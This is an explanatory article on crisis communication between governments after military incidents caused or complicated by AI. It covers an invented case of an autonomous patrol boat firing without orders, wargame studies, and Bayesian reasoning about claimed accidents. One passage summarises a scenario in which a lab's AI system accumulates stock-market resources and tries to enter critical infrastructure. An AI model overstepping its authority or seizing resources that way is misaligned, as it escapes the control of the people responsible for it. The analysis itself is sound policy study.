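# Crisis communication after military and security incidents caused or complicated by AI

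## What an AI incident is and what a crisis message must do

Crisis communication between states is the exchange of messages by which governments and militaries try to keep each other from mistaking an event for a decision to fight. A crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see a real chance of war and have little time to decide. The modern practice dates from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union began working on their communications after the Cuban missile crisis and agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline between their leaders, according to *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Artificial intelligence complicates the practice. When software steers a vessel, picks out a target or summarises intelligence, and something goes wrong, the government that owns the software may not know at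 once what happened or why.

In an invented case, two states, A and B, claim the same reef, and their coast guards have faced each other across it for a week. A also keeps an uncrewed patrol boat there. Some uncrewed systems have a remote pilot, but this one is autonomous. It steers itself and may fire its gun under rules that A's navy loaded before it left port. When one of B's cutters turns towards the reef, the boat fires a burst into the cutter's wheelhouse and wounds two sailors. The boat's data link then goes dead.

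Ten minutes later, officials in B's capital have a radio call from the cutter, its position, a report of two casualties and perhaps a video from somebody's phone. They know whose boat fired, but not whether anyone in A ordered the shot, whether the boat will fire again, or whether more is coming elsewhere. Officials in A's capital may know less. Their operations centre has the last data from the boat, which show that the gun fired, and there is no crew to call. The duty officer knows that he gave no order, but he cannot yet rule out that somebody else did or that an intruder had taken over the boat, and he does not know whether it malfunctioned. A's government therefore cannot yet give B the explanation it is waiting for.

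### The terms

The burst of fire is already a signal, which is a statement or action from which another state infers intentions, whether or not anyone meant to convey them. It is also an AI incident, meaning a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm and needs an urgent response. This definition adapts one from Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a 2026 proposal from the research group IAPS. Their definition also requires the response to be large in scale, which would exclude the burst at the reef. One burst from one boat may need only a phone call, but that call must come within the hour. Both definitions exclude slow problems, such as a model whose accuracy decays over months.

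There is no generally accepted definition of an AI incident. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found none when it drew up a plan for an American reporting hub, so it used definitions from the OECD. Participants in a workshop organised by OpenAI and a Berkeley security laboratory could not settle which model behaviours would count as an incident, according to the proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023). Two governments that count different things as incidents cannot set a trigger, the agreed threshold at which one sends the other a message. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) lists shared definitions first among the four jobs of the standing dialogue it proposes.

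After the shooting, A owes B a notification, a factual message to another government that an incident has happened or may happen. Elmgren and Koh prefer that word to "reporting", which sounds regulatory. A may send the notification over a hotline, a standing direct link between governments or militaries that carries urgent messages by text or voice. A script is wording, codes or a form that the two sides agreed on beforehand, so that the duty officer only has to fill in the details and send the message.

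Hotlines, notifications and scripts are all confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps that make states' behaviour more predictable to each other. Following the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, CNAS divides these measures into information-sharing and communication, inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness. In arms control, a related approach, states agree to give up certain weapons or uses of them. Confidence-building measures require less of states, and Shoker and colleagues point out that states can also change or discard them more easily.

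A notification is weak evidence that the shot was an accident, because a government that had ordered the shot to test B's nerve would say the same thing. A costly signal is an action that a state with hostile intentions would be reluctant to take. A could, for instance, recall every boat of that type to port, which would weaken its hold on the reef while they stayed there. CNAS faces the same problem with a proposal to mark autonomous craft with lights or radio signals that show how autonomous they are. Nothing obliges a navy to mark its boats truthfully, so the markings would help only where states gain from honesty and have little to gain from deception. Experiments and wargames can test how far rivals believe a claim of accident.

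### Three routes to a conflict nobody wanted

Shoker and colleagues distinguish between accidents, inadvertent escalation and unintentional conflict, drawing on a 2021 article by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. The reef example can illustrate each.

They define an accident as an event in which an AI system malfunctions. For example, the boat's image classifier mistakes a fire hose for a gun barrel, and the boat shoots.

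They define inadvertent escalation as leaders or operators intensifying a situation by using AI systems inappropriately. For example, an admiral might send a boat into a crowded standoff when his engineers had tested it only in open water. Other writers use the term more widely. In *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas applies it to deliberate acts that unintentionally lead the adversary to escalate, as when a government crosses a line without realising how seriously the other side takes it. Her definition is more useful because it also covers a government that used its systems properly but misjudged its adversary.

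Unintentional conflict comes about when uncertainty about an algorithm's behaviour makes it harder for states to signal to each other. This can happen without the boat firing. Suppose A orders the boat to hold its position, to show resolve without starting a fight. B sees that the boat is not moving but cannot tell whether the cause is a political decision or a lost connection. If A then withdraws the boat as a conciliatory gesture, B may think its battery is low. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a system's level of autonomy is not directly observable. Messages can probably do the most good on this route, because the whole problem is one of interpretation.

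The word "accident" fits badly when an autonomous system follows its programming correctly but does something that a commander would not have wanted from a human in the same place, a possibility CNAS describes. Suppose A's boat was programmed to fire on any vessel that came within 300 metres at speed and ignored two warnings, and the cutter had swerved to miss a fishing boat. Nothing malfunctioned. If A announces a malfunction in the first hour and its engineers later find that the boat obeyed its rules, A will have told B something false at a dangerous moment. It is safer for A to say "No one in our command intended this", provided it has checked that this is true.

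It is unclear how likely any of this is. Puscas writes that accidental wars and inadvertent escalation have been relatively rare because, under high tension, human leaders have more often than not looked for a way out. Horowitz, who also co-wrote the CNAS report, adds that many alarming arguments about AI and nuclear weapons assume that militaries will act against their own strong interest in keeping control, and that there is little evidence on how they will use AI with these weapons. But the leaders Puscas describes had people at the scene who could exercise restraint and explain themselves afterwards, and the patrol boat has no crew to do either.

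### Caused and complicated

In the reef incident, the AI system's own action is the harmful event, so we can say that it caused the incident. AI complicates an incident when the harm depends on the judgement of a person who acts, or is about to act, on something that an AI system got wrong or that somebody used AI to fake.

A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers both. It describes offensive operations that use AI, or that interfere with an enemy's AI, and cause failures nobody foresaw. It also describes poorly trained or insecure systems that give decision-makers bad information. The last case it describes can arise even if an AI system has never given a wrong answer. A government discovers that someone has compromised the system, begins to doubt whether its critical forces would work or survive, and escalates on purpose because war looks close.

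Many of the complications will come from decision-support systems, software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for a commander who still makes the decision. Puscas warns that people under stress tend to trust such systems more, and that polished graphics may make this worse. The standard precedent involves Aegis, an automated combat system that is not AI in the present sense. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which used Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. According to Shoker and colleagues, Aegis at first identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and the operators kept to that reading even after the system showed a civilian one. The commander of another American ship nearby had worked out that the aircraft was civilian, but he trusted Aegis above his own judgement and did not pass his assessment on.

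Forgery complicates incidents from outside. In March 2022 a fabricated video showed President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Shoker and colleagues also discuss fakes that could take part in a live conversation, which would be a problem for any hotline that depends on recognising a voice. They discuss series of fakes, too, released between real events, that together form a believable false history.

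Whether AI caused an incident or only complicated it affects who has to write the crisis message and what it must say. If an AI system caused the incident, its owner writes, and the core of the message is "our system did this". If AI only complicated the incident, a government may not realize that it has a faulty reading, and may send a message that is sincere but wrong. In other cases, the victim of a forgery has to send the first message and prove that something did not happen. A government that has found the error may still hesitate to admit it, because doing so would show a rival where its warning or command systems are weak.

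### What AI changes for the sender

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines a malfunction in the South China Sea involving one of the many autonomous systems that the United States plans to deploy, or a system there losing contact with its swarm. Washington would want the Chinese military to know that the system's behavior is unintended. That message is harder to send than it sounds, in several ways.

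The first problem is time. Chinese writers speak of a "battlefield singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. Even short of that, if B's next cutter carries its own automated gun, the two machines can finish an exchange before either foreign ministry has alerted anyone, let alone cleared a text with lawyers, intelligence staff and the head of government. Stopping the fighting may take even longer. CNAS points out that operators who have lost the link to an autonomous system cannot recall it, and compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which the armies fought because news that negotiators had made peace had not yet reached them.

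The cause may also stay unknown for days. The records may be aboard a boat that is not responding. Engineers may have to recreate the conditions, and they have to rule out both an intrusion and tampering with the training data. Horowitz notes that it is difficult to signal that something is an accident when software is involved. A navy can give a rival a photograph of a broken rudder, but it will be much less willing to share the code that controls its guns.

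Attribution means establishing which system, operator and state were behind an event, and whether a person ordered it. At the reef, B can establish most of this by looking at the boat, but nobody can tell whether a person ordered the act. Shoker and colleagues observe that outsiders struggle to separate the contributions of people and software that work as a team. They cite the dispute over a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which a 2021 UN report presented as a lethal autonomous weapon in use. CNAS concedes that the problem is not new, since governments have always had to wonder whether a foreign captain was acting on orders. In that case, however, the captain's own government could ask him.

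Finally, the system may belong to a company, since most developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, are not governments. In Ruhl's second scenario, China learns that a civilian laboratory in a third country has trained a system that is now accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Before the laboratory's government can notify anybody, someone at the company has to notice the problem and tell an official. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, treats that step as "incident reporting", a formal notice to a designated government body, separate from the routine exchange of safety knowledge. Elmgren and Koh admit that such reporting is underdeveloped in both the United States and China, but they would still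 open a channel between the two governments because waiting for mature domestic systems may take too long. That seems right, though some early notifications will contain little beyond a company's first account.

### The tasks of the first message

Two nuclear agreements, neither involving AI, set precedents for sending a message before the facts are known. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) required Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Because the duty covered unexplained incidents, neither side could wait for an explanation before writing. They were to use the hotline for urgent messages "in situations requiring prompt clarification", according to a summary from FAS. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents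 requires states to report an accident whose radioactive release could matter to another state, according to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency. The report must give the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility, the "assumed or established cause" and the foreseeable development, all "as then available", according to the treaty text published by the United Nations.

A crisis message about an AI incident must do five things. The first is to report what happened, for example, "At 06:40, at this position, one of our uncrewed vessels fired on your cutter." Admitting ownership reveals little, since B has seen the boat.

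The sender then states what it knows about intent, and how it knows. Elmgren and Koh would limit their channel to technical facts and exclude attribution. This makes sense for a stolen model or a runaway program, where an argument over blame could wreck the exchange. After a shooting, though, it would leave out what B most needs to hear, which is whether A intended it. A reasonable compromise is for A to speak only about itself and say only what it has checked. For example, A could say that its operations centre gave no order to fire, that it is asking its other commands, and that it does not know the cause.

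The message must next state whether the danger continues. For A, the honest answer is that it does, because the boat is armed and does not respond. B's captains need to know this more urgently than they need any expression of regret.

The sender should also make a specific request, such as "Please keep your vessels five miles from the boat until we have disabled it, and do not board it." B can pass this straight to its ships, whereas "We call for restraint" doesn't tell a captain what to do. B's answer also gives A some idea of how B has interpreted the incident. Such a request is easier to make in private. CNAS notes that direct messages reach only the intended audience and ease the pressure on leaders to save face or look strong. But because a phone video is circulating, A will also need to make a public statement.

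The sender also promises the next update at a stated time and sends it on time even if there is nothing new to report, because B will otherwise read the silence as another signal. If A has promised an update by 07:45 and its engineers have found nothing by then, A writes at 07:45 to say so and gives the time of the next update.

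## How machine actions are misread, and whether a claim of accident is believed

By the time A's first message arrives, officials in B have formed a view of the shooting from what they saw the boat do. That view may be wrong, because people tend to judge a vessel's movements by what a human captain would mean by them. Two American research institutes have studied what happens when such machines are involved in a crisis. They used wargames, in which players act as officials or commanders and decide what to do as an invented crisis unfolds.

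### Speed, restraint and crews

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous systems might affect deterrence in non-nuclear conflicts. Players could adjust how autonomous their systems were, and they used the settings to signal resolve and commitment.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), by the Vox correspondent Joshua Keating, retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz about the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy might have had a system that would fire, without waiting for his order, on any Soviet ship trying to run the American blockade. If Soviet leaders had believed this, they could not have hoped that he would back down. The reasoning is like that of a driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window so that the other driver knows he cannot swerve.

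This kind of signal makes it harder for a government to claim credibly later that an incident was an accident. B cannot see how autonomous a boat is, so A has to announce it. Once A has announced that its boats will fire without human approval, it can hardly tell B after a shooting that nobody in A wanted it. B will reply that A chose to let the boat fire on its own.

In RAND's game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. At the reef, an automated gun on B's next cutter could classify a warning burst from A's boat as an attack and return fire before anyone had decided to fight. Keating cites Paul Scharre of CNAS, who compares such escalation to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% within minutes. The index recovered in less than an hour, but two governments could not recover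 that quickly from a clash that killed sailors on both sides. The recordings might mislead them further. A human crew could return fire within a second only if it was ready and waiting, so an officer used to human crews may take a machine's quick reaction as proof of a plan.

The RAND study also lists among its implications that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation. This is expert judgement rather than a result of the game, but it is plausible. Conciliatory signals often consist of doing less than one could, as when a captain slows down or points his gun away. Software built to detect threats will have categories for approaching and aiming, but perhaps none for offering the other side a way out. James Johnson, who wrote a book on AI and nuclear strategy, told Keating that an AI system might miss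 such chances without malfunctioning, because nobody had designed it to handle ambiguity.

At the reef, B's cutter might back off 200 metres as a gesture of reassurance. If A's boat is programmed to keep a constant distance, it follows. B sees A advance in response, while nobody in A knows that B made a gesture. An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation lists the new relationships that such machines create: people will have to deter machines, machines will have to deter people, and machines will have to deter each other.

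A machine's action can also look like a threat that nobody intended. Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar, gave Keating the example of an American attempt to destroy a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. The launch fails, so the battle-management software reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The substitution makes sense if the only aim is to hit the target, but it would leave the Chinese seconds rather than minutes to decide whether they were under nuclear attack. They might well wonder why the Americans had chosen to fire from so close.

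RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, yet replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. Both findings can be true if allies care mainly that the forces are still there, while opponents care about what would happen if they attacked them. Sinking a crewed ship kills people, which puts their government under more pressure to respond than losing a drone would. Suppose that after an accident, A replaces its uncrewed patrol boats at the reef with crewed ships so that someone on the scene can talk to B. A may see this as a precaution, but B may see a more serious force arriving, so A would have to explain the change before the ships left port.

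### The Hoover game on Taiwan

The Hoover Institution at Stanford has run a game on AI and crisis escalation with many groups. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 players in 48 teams, for comparison with language models. The players had backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the armed forces or government.

The players took the roles of senior American officials advising the president, including the deputy secretaries of state and defense and the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific. Their briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), sets the crisis in 2026. Washington announces new missiles for Taiwan, Chinese forces hold exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion, and an American carrier group sails towards the Taiwan Strait. Boats of China's maritime militia crowd the American ships and fire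 light weapons at a helicopter, hitting no one. The American commander decides not to fire back.

The commander then asks for permission to switch on an AI-enabled defence system. It links the defences of all the ships in the group, ranks targets and tells friend from foe. It can fire by itself or with a person making the final decision. The players learn that the system has passed its tests but that nobody has used it in a crisis. They also learn that the group fights 25% to 30% more effectively when the system is fully autonomous. The president wants them to protect American lives first, then limit damage to the ships, then avoid escalation.

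In the first move, each team recommended rules for opening fire, with options ranging from holding fire at all costs to letting the system choose its targets and shoot. The organisers told some teams, chosen at random, that the system assessed threats correctly 70% to 85% of the time, and told the rest 95% to 99%. They also randomly varied whether teams heard that the crew had only basic training on the system or was well trained.

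At the start of the second move, the president had approved the system, regardless of what each team had recommended. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer connected to the system had opened fire on the militia and caused significant casualties. Users on Chinese social media were calling the dead fishermen heroes and demanding punishment. The organisers then gave each team one of two Chinese responses at random. In one, the foreign ministry expressed outrage but called for calm, and the militia withdrew from around the carrier group, although the Chinese military planned live-fire exercises. In the other, China claimed control of the sea and air around Taiwan, and American intelligence reported a secret speech in which Xi Jinping said that the time was ripe for reunification. The teams chose their own responses from a list that included diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations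 and attack.

The system's accuracy and the crew's training made no statistically significant difference to what the teams did, but China's posture did. This suggests that officials decide how to respond to an accident largely by what the other side does next. That is encouraging for crisis communication, because a government can still choose its next move after a shot has been fired. It is less comfortable that teams whose system might misjudge almost a third of threats were not detectably more careful than teams with a nearly perfect one.

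Even the good system would have made mistakes in this scenario. If it had made one assessment in each of 300 incidents with 95% accuracy, about 15 would have been wrong. Most would probably not have led to shooting, but an engineer could have predicted that some errors would occur. An American claim that the system "did not perform as intended" would then be true and would answer a charge of intent, but China could still accuse Washington of recklessness for knowingly accepting the risk.

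Lamparth and colleagues also found that 94% of the teams that began aggressively were aggressive again after the misfire, compared with 65% of those that began with restraint. But they defined aggression broadly, using a classification they call subjective. In the second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalation, while gathering intelligence and deterring China both counted as aggressive, so the 65% may include teams that did not want to fight.

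In autumn 2025, Keating played a version of the game in which he and his teammates, a bipartisan group of Washington staffers and China specialists, were vice chairs of the commission that runs China's armed forces. Their system had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Like every other group, they switched it on but required a human order before it could fire. A few days later it malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing Americans. American politicians called for revenge, American ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that Trump was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan.

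The safeguard that Keating's team chose would have made its claim of accident harder to believe. If Beijing had said publicly that a person always gives the order to fire, Washington would have had to accept that both the targeting and the safeguard had failed, when it would have been simpler to conclude that somebody gave the order.

### What a wargame can prove

Both versions of the Hoover game script the misfire, so neither can show that AI-enabled defences are likely to misfire. They show how people who know the subject behave after one. RAND's game shows that speed can produce inadvertent escalation, but not how often it would. It is reasonable to hold such games to a much lower standard than prediction. Yuna Wong, the RAND study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that a good game raises questions about what just happened and leads to insights that you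 had not thought of.

Randomised games provide somewhat stronger evidence of cause. The Hoover game randomly assigned which version of China each team faced, so China's posture probably caused the difference in their responses. The crisis games in *Algorithmic Stability*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, also used randomisation, varying what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI. Sample size still limits what these games can detect. If the organisers split the 48 Hoover teams evenly, each side of a comparison has about 24, and a modest effect of accuracy or training could easily go unnoticed.

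A game's findings also depend on who is playing. An article in the strategy magazine War on the Rocks describes wargame results as "human data" that reflect the players' professional beliefs and tolerance for risk. This is a serious problem when Americans play Chinese leaders. In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) adapted the Hoover scenario and had the same China team play separately against a committee of people and one simulated by GPT-4. The China team backed down against the people, who made more threats, but attacked two Taiwanese island groups when it faced the more conciliatory model. Jaffer and Jones think the model's tendency to avoid confrontation may have encouraged the attack. They also warn that the game had no robust control, and that the China team was American and may have assumed that Chinese leaders think as Americans do.

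If their reading is right, a government that offers only reassurance after an accident may invite more pressure. But one game cannot establish that, and Americans may be especially poor substitutes for Chinese officials in judging whether a claim of accident would be believed. Keating recalls the accidental American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which caused a diplomatic crisis even though relations were comparatively friendly. A Chinese official judging another American claim of accident would probably remember Belgrade, while an American playing that official may not think of it.

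### Why "it was the machine" is cheap to say

In the Hoover game run by Lamparth and colleagues, the organisers wrote China's reaction in advance, so nobody playing the Chinese government had to decide whether the misfire was really an accident. Signalling theory, which economists and political scientists use to study when one side should believe another, offers a way to think about that decision.

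Economists call a message "cheap talk" when it is as easy to send if it is false as if it is true. The claim that a machine caused an incident is close to cheap talk, because a state that attacked deliberately can make it too. The state that receives the claim should therefore ask how much more often honest states would make it than hostile ones.

As an invented example, suppose B considers an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely, so that of 200 shootings, 100 are accidents and 100 are attacks. The state responsible claims an accident after 95 of the accidents and 80 of the attacks. It stays silent after the other five accidents, perhaps because it does not yet know what happened. B then hears the claim 175 times, and it is true 95 times, so hearing it should raise B's belief in an accident from 50% to about 54%.

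Suppose the state also grounds its whole fleet of similar boats. States do this after 90 of the 100 accidents but only 20 of the attacks, because an attacker usually wants its boats for further operations. Of the 110 groundings B sees, 90 follow accidents, so its belief that the incident was an accident should rise to about 82%.

This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an accident after a signal equal the odds before it, multiplied by the share of honest states that would send the signal and divided by the share of hostile states that would. The claim multiplies the odds by about 1.2 and grounding multiplies them by 4.5. How far this moves B depends on where it started:

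| B's belief in an accident beforehand | After the claim alone | After seeing the fleet grounded |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 33% |
| 50% | 54% | 82% |
| 80% | 83% | 95% |

In the first row, B is almost certain at first that the shot was deliberate, as it might be after a week of confrontation. Even after the fleet is grounded, B thinks an attack is twice as likely as an accident.

The difference between 54% and 82% can change B's decision. Suppose B would lose three times as much by trusting A after a deliberate attack as by retaliating after an accident. B should then hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that the shot was an accident. B is only 54% sure after A's claim, but 82% sure after A grounds the fleet. If B expected to lose nine times as much by trusting A wrongly, it would need to be more than 90% sure, and neither signal would be enough.

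A still has to say that the incident was an accident, even though saying so will persuade hardly anyone. In the example, B hears nothing after five of the accidents and 20 of the attacks, so silence should lower B's belief in an accident to 20%.

Failing to ground the fleet is worse still. The boats would stay out after ten accidents and 80 attacks, so B's belief that the shot was an accident should fall to 11%. But if A has nothing else to defend the reef with, it may keep the boats at sea even after an accident, and B should allow for that. If only 40% of honest states in A's position would ground their boats, B's belief should fall only to 43% when A keeps them out. A should therefore explain why it cannot stand the boats down and offer something else instead.

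All these percentages are B's guesses about what other governments would do, and a suspicious B will guess differently. If B believes that 60% of attackers would ground their fleet as a trick, seeing the fleet grounded raises its belief in an accident only to 60%. B also should not count the claim and the grounding as separate evidence. Practically every state that grounds its boats will also say why, so the claim adds little to what the grounding already shows.

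### Signals that cost something

A high price alone does not make a signal convincing if a hostile state would pay it as readily as an honest one. There are several things A could offer after the shooting:

| Signal | What it costs the sender | How a hostile state could fake or blunt it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing down similar systems | Patrol coverage, and a weaker hold on the disputed area | Attack with other forces, or send the boats back out a week later |
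| Sharing logs | Secrets about sensors, rules for opening fire and software faults | Edit the logs or release only part of them |
| Joint inquiry | Foreign access to equipment and staff, and loss of control over the findings | Agree at once, then delay |
| Compensation | Money, and a precedent for later claims | Pay, if the attack was worth more than the bill |

Standing down the boats is probably the best early signal because B can use its satellites and ships to check that they return to port. B would find it harder to check whether a system like the one in the Hoover game had been stood down, because that system is software connecting crewed ships. The navy could switch the software off or back on without any visible change. To give B a visible signal, the navy might also have to pull back the ships, losing protection unrelated to the software.

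Logs provide more evidence of the cause, but B has to trust that A has not altered them. To prepare for this, each navy could regularly give a neutral party a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The fingerprint would not reveal the contents. If the navy later chose to release the logs, the fingerprint would show whether anyone had edited them since it was taken, though not whether they were accurate in the first place. This method would not cover records still aboard a boat that has lost its link.

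A joint inquiry works differently because its real disadvantages for A come later. An honest state gives up some secrets, while a hostile one also risks being found out. But an inquiry takes weeks or months and B may have to decide within the hour, so at first B has only A's promise. A can make the promise more convincing by naming a place and time at which B's experts may come aboard.

Compensation is the weakest evidence of intent, because paying two wounded sailors is a negligible expense for an honest state and a hostile one alike. It can still make it easier for B's leaders to tell their public that A has accepted responsibility. A should make clear that it is paying because it owned the boat, whatever the inquiry finds about the cause.

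### Whom the public blames

Survey experiments provide some evidence on how people assign blame when machines share in a decision. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three on a representative sample of the American public. They varied how much autonomy the machine and the person had, then asked about support for using force, trust in the systems, and blame for the drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. The level of autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was. As the machine's autonomy increased, people placed less blame on the operator and less trust in them.

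The respondents may have shifted blame from the operator to commanders, the manufacturer or the government, so total blame may not have fallen. They were also members of the public. The leader of a rival state has intelligence reports that they lacked, and may face a second attack if he is too trusting.

The finding on blame still matters for crisis messages. If saying that the machine acted alone makes the operator look less guilty, people in A have a reason to say so that has nothing to do with B. An officer who fired without authority could tell his own capital that the boat malfunctioned, and A's government might then pass on the false claim in good faith. B should allow for this, and so should the official in A who drafts the message, whose only source for the claim may be that officer.

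### Attacks disguised as malfunctions

The obvious objection is that states will use claimed malfunctions as cover for attacks. If rivals get used to accepting that autonomous systems sometimes misfire, a government can order an attack, blame the software and keep whatever it gained. The United States tried a similar cover story, though no AI was involved, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. The United States first claimed that the aircraft had been doing weather research and that the pilot had reported trouble with his oxygen. The story collapsed when Khrushchev revealed that he had the pilot, alive, which is evidence that capturing an uncrewed boat could not provide.

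The objection is right about the claim itself, and the example above allows for it by assuming that 80% of attackers would lie. B should therefore not rely on the claim, but it doesn't follow that B should ignore everything else A does, or that A cannot show that it is honest.

Falsely claiming an accident can also hurt the government that does it. By blaming its software, it tells rivals and weapons customers that the software is unreliable. It then has to take the boats out of service, which weakens its position, or keep using them, which suggests that it was lying. It also can't use the excuse often, because real malfunctions should sometimes embarrass their owner or hit something of no military value. If A's boats only ever misfire when this helps A, B has good reason to doubt the next explanation.

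B can apply the same test to a single incident. Suppose one in ten real malfunctions would happen at a time and place that helped A, compared with eight in ten attacks. If B starts from even odds, the convenient timing alone should lower its belief in an accident to 11%, and grounding the fleet would raise it only to 36%. This argument needs care, because in a crisis navies send out more boats and expose them to untested situations, so real malfunctions will also cluster at suspicious moments. The Hoover misfire, for example, came after hundreds of close encounters.

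A can weaken the suspicion that the shot was deliberate by giving up any advantage it gained. If the burst drove B's cutter away from the reef, A could pull its own vessels back and invite the cutter to return. An honest state would lose little by doing this, because it never meant to move the cutter, while an attacker would lose what it wanted. This would not work if the purpose was to frighten B's crews or see how B reacted, because A would keep that benefit.

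A's earlier conduct also matters, because if its boats have kept to published rules for years, B can at least see that this behaviour was unusual. A has reason to adopt such rules even if B does not. According to Breaking Defense, experts in a CNAS and Hoover exercise favoured adopting safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China ignored them.

B can also use a claim of accident that it doesn't believe. A state that attacks and then calls the attack an accident is not openly declaring war, and B may welcome a reason not to retaliate. But A may be stalling while it prepares another attack, so B should accept the explanation only for a limited period and keep its forces ready. It might reply: "We have received your explanation. Our ships will hold fire and stay five miles from the boat until noon. By then we expect to see your other boats in port."

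## Warning systems and AI advisers that read an adversary's signals

Automated systems may interpret A's actions before B's officials do. Radars and satellites monitor A's forces, software sorts what they detect, and a language model may draft the assessment that a minister reads. Such a system can mistake a harmless event for an attack, and A may never learn of the mistake. The best-known precedent is a 1995 alarm in Russia's warning system, which did not involve AI.

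### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from an island off Norway's north-west coast to study the northern lights. They had followed their usual procedure, asking the Norwegian foreign ministry on 21 December to notify neighbouring countries of a launch between 15 January and 10 February, according to the Nuclear Museum. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, says thirty countries were notified, including Russia. The notice gave the place but no exact time, because the timing depended on the weather.

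The Russian radar crews did not know about the launch. The Nuclear Museum says a bureaucratic error probably kept the notice from reaching Russian officials, while EUCOM says Russia knew about the launch but nobody told the radar technicians. Officials may also have received the notice and assumed the launch was routine. Norwegian scientists had launched 607 rockets since 1962, and a clerk could easily have missed that this one, a Black Brant XII, was much bigger than the others.

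The rocket looked like an American missile on Russian radar. One of its stages burned out at about the height and speed expected of a Trident, which American submarines carry, according to Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015). The rocket then coasted into the corridor that missiles from North Dakota would use to reach Moscow. Although a single missile would be an unusual way to start a nuclear war, the Russian military had studied a scenario in which one warhead exploded at high altitude and blinded its radars just before the main attack.

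The radar operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty decided to pass the alert to the highest levels, according to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*. In the usual account, the alarm then activated the briefcase from which the Russian president can order a nuclear strike, and Boris Yeltsin conferred with his advisers until they could see that the rocket was flying away from Russia. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a US Missile*.

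Experts disagree about how close this came to war. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares the Western and Russian accounts. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, rated the danger three out of ten. He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, and he finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the day after. He also points out that Russia did not plan to launch anything in response to a single missile. The Kremlin had reason to dramatize the story because the war in Chechnya had made its army look weak. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, Russia has never officially disclosed the details, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Podvig's account seems more likely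 to me than Pry's.

 

Whatever Yeltsin saw, the notice failed in its main purpose, which was to keep the warning centre's operators from being surprised. A short message sent directly to the centre on the morning of the launch would have been more useful than a letter sent five weeks earlier. It would have needed to begin with the fact that this rocket was larger than the previous 607.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the warning and reported a malfunction. Unlike the 1995 incident, in which radars tracked a real rocket and people misjudged what it was, the 1983 alarm involved no missiles. Advance notice could not have helped Petrov because the Americans had nothing to announce. If Moscow had asked, they could only have denied an attack, as they would have done during a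 real one.

### How a precaution becomes a signal

Neither alarm led to a visible military response that the other side had to interpret. Dennis Phua considers cases where a warning does lead to such a response in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He argues that a government needs less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what a warning means, so it tends to take the precaution first. The other side then has to interpret that precaution.

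Suppose that two days after the shooting at the reef, B's warning software flags unusual radio traffic at A's main naval base. A may be preparing an attack or only recalling its patrol boats. B's admiral has two frigates in port. If losing them at the pier would be 20 times as bad as sending them to sea, he should send them as soon as he thinks the chance of an attack is above 5%, even though he may still be almost sure that none is coming.

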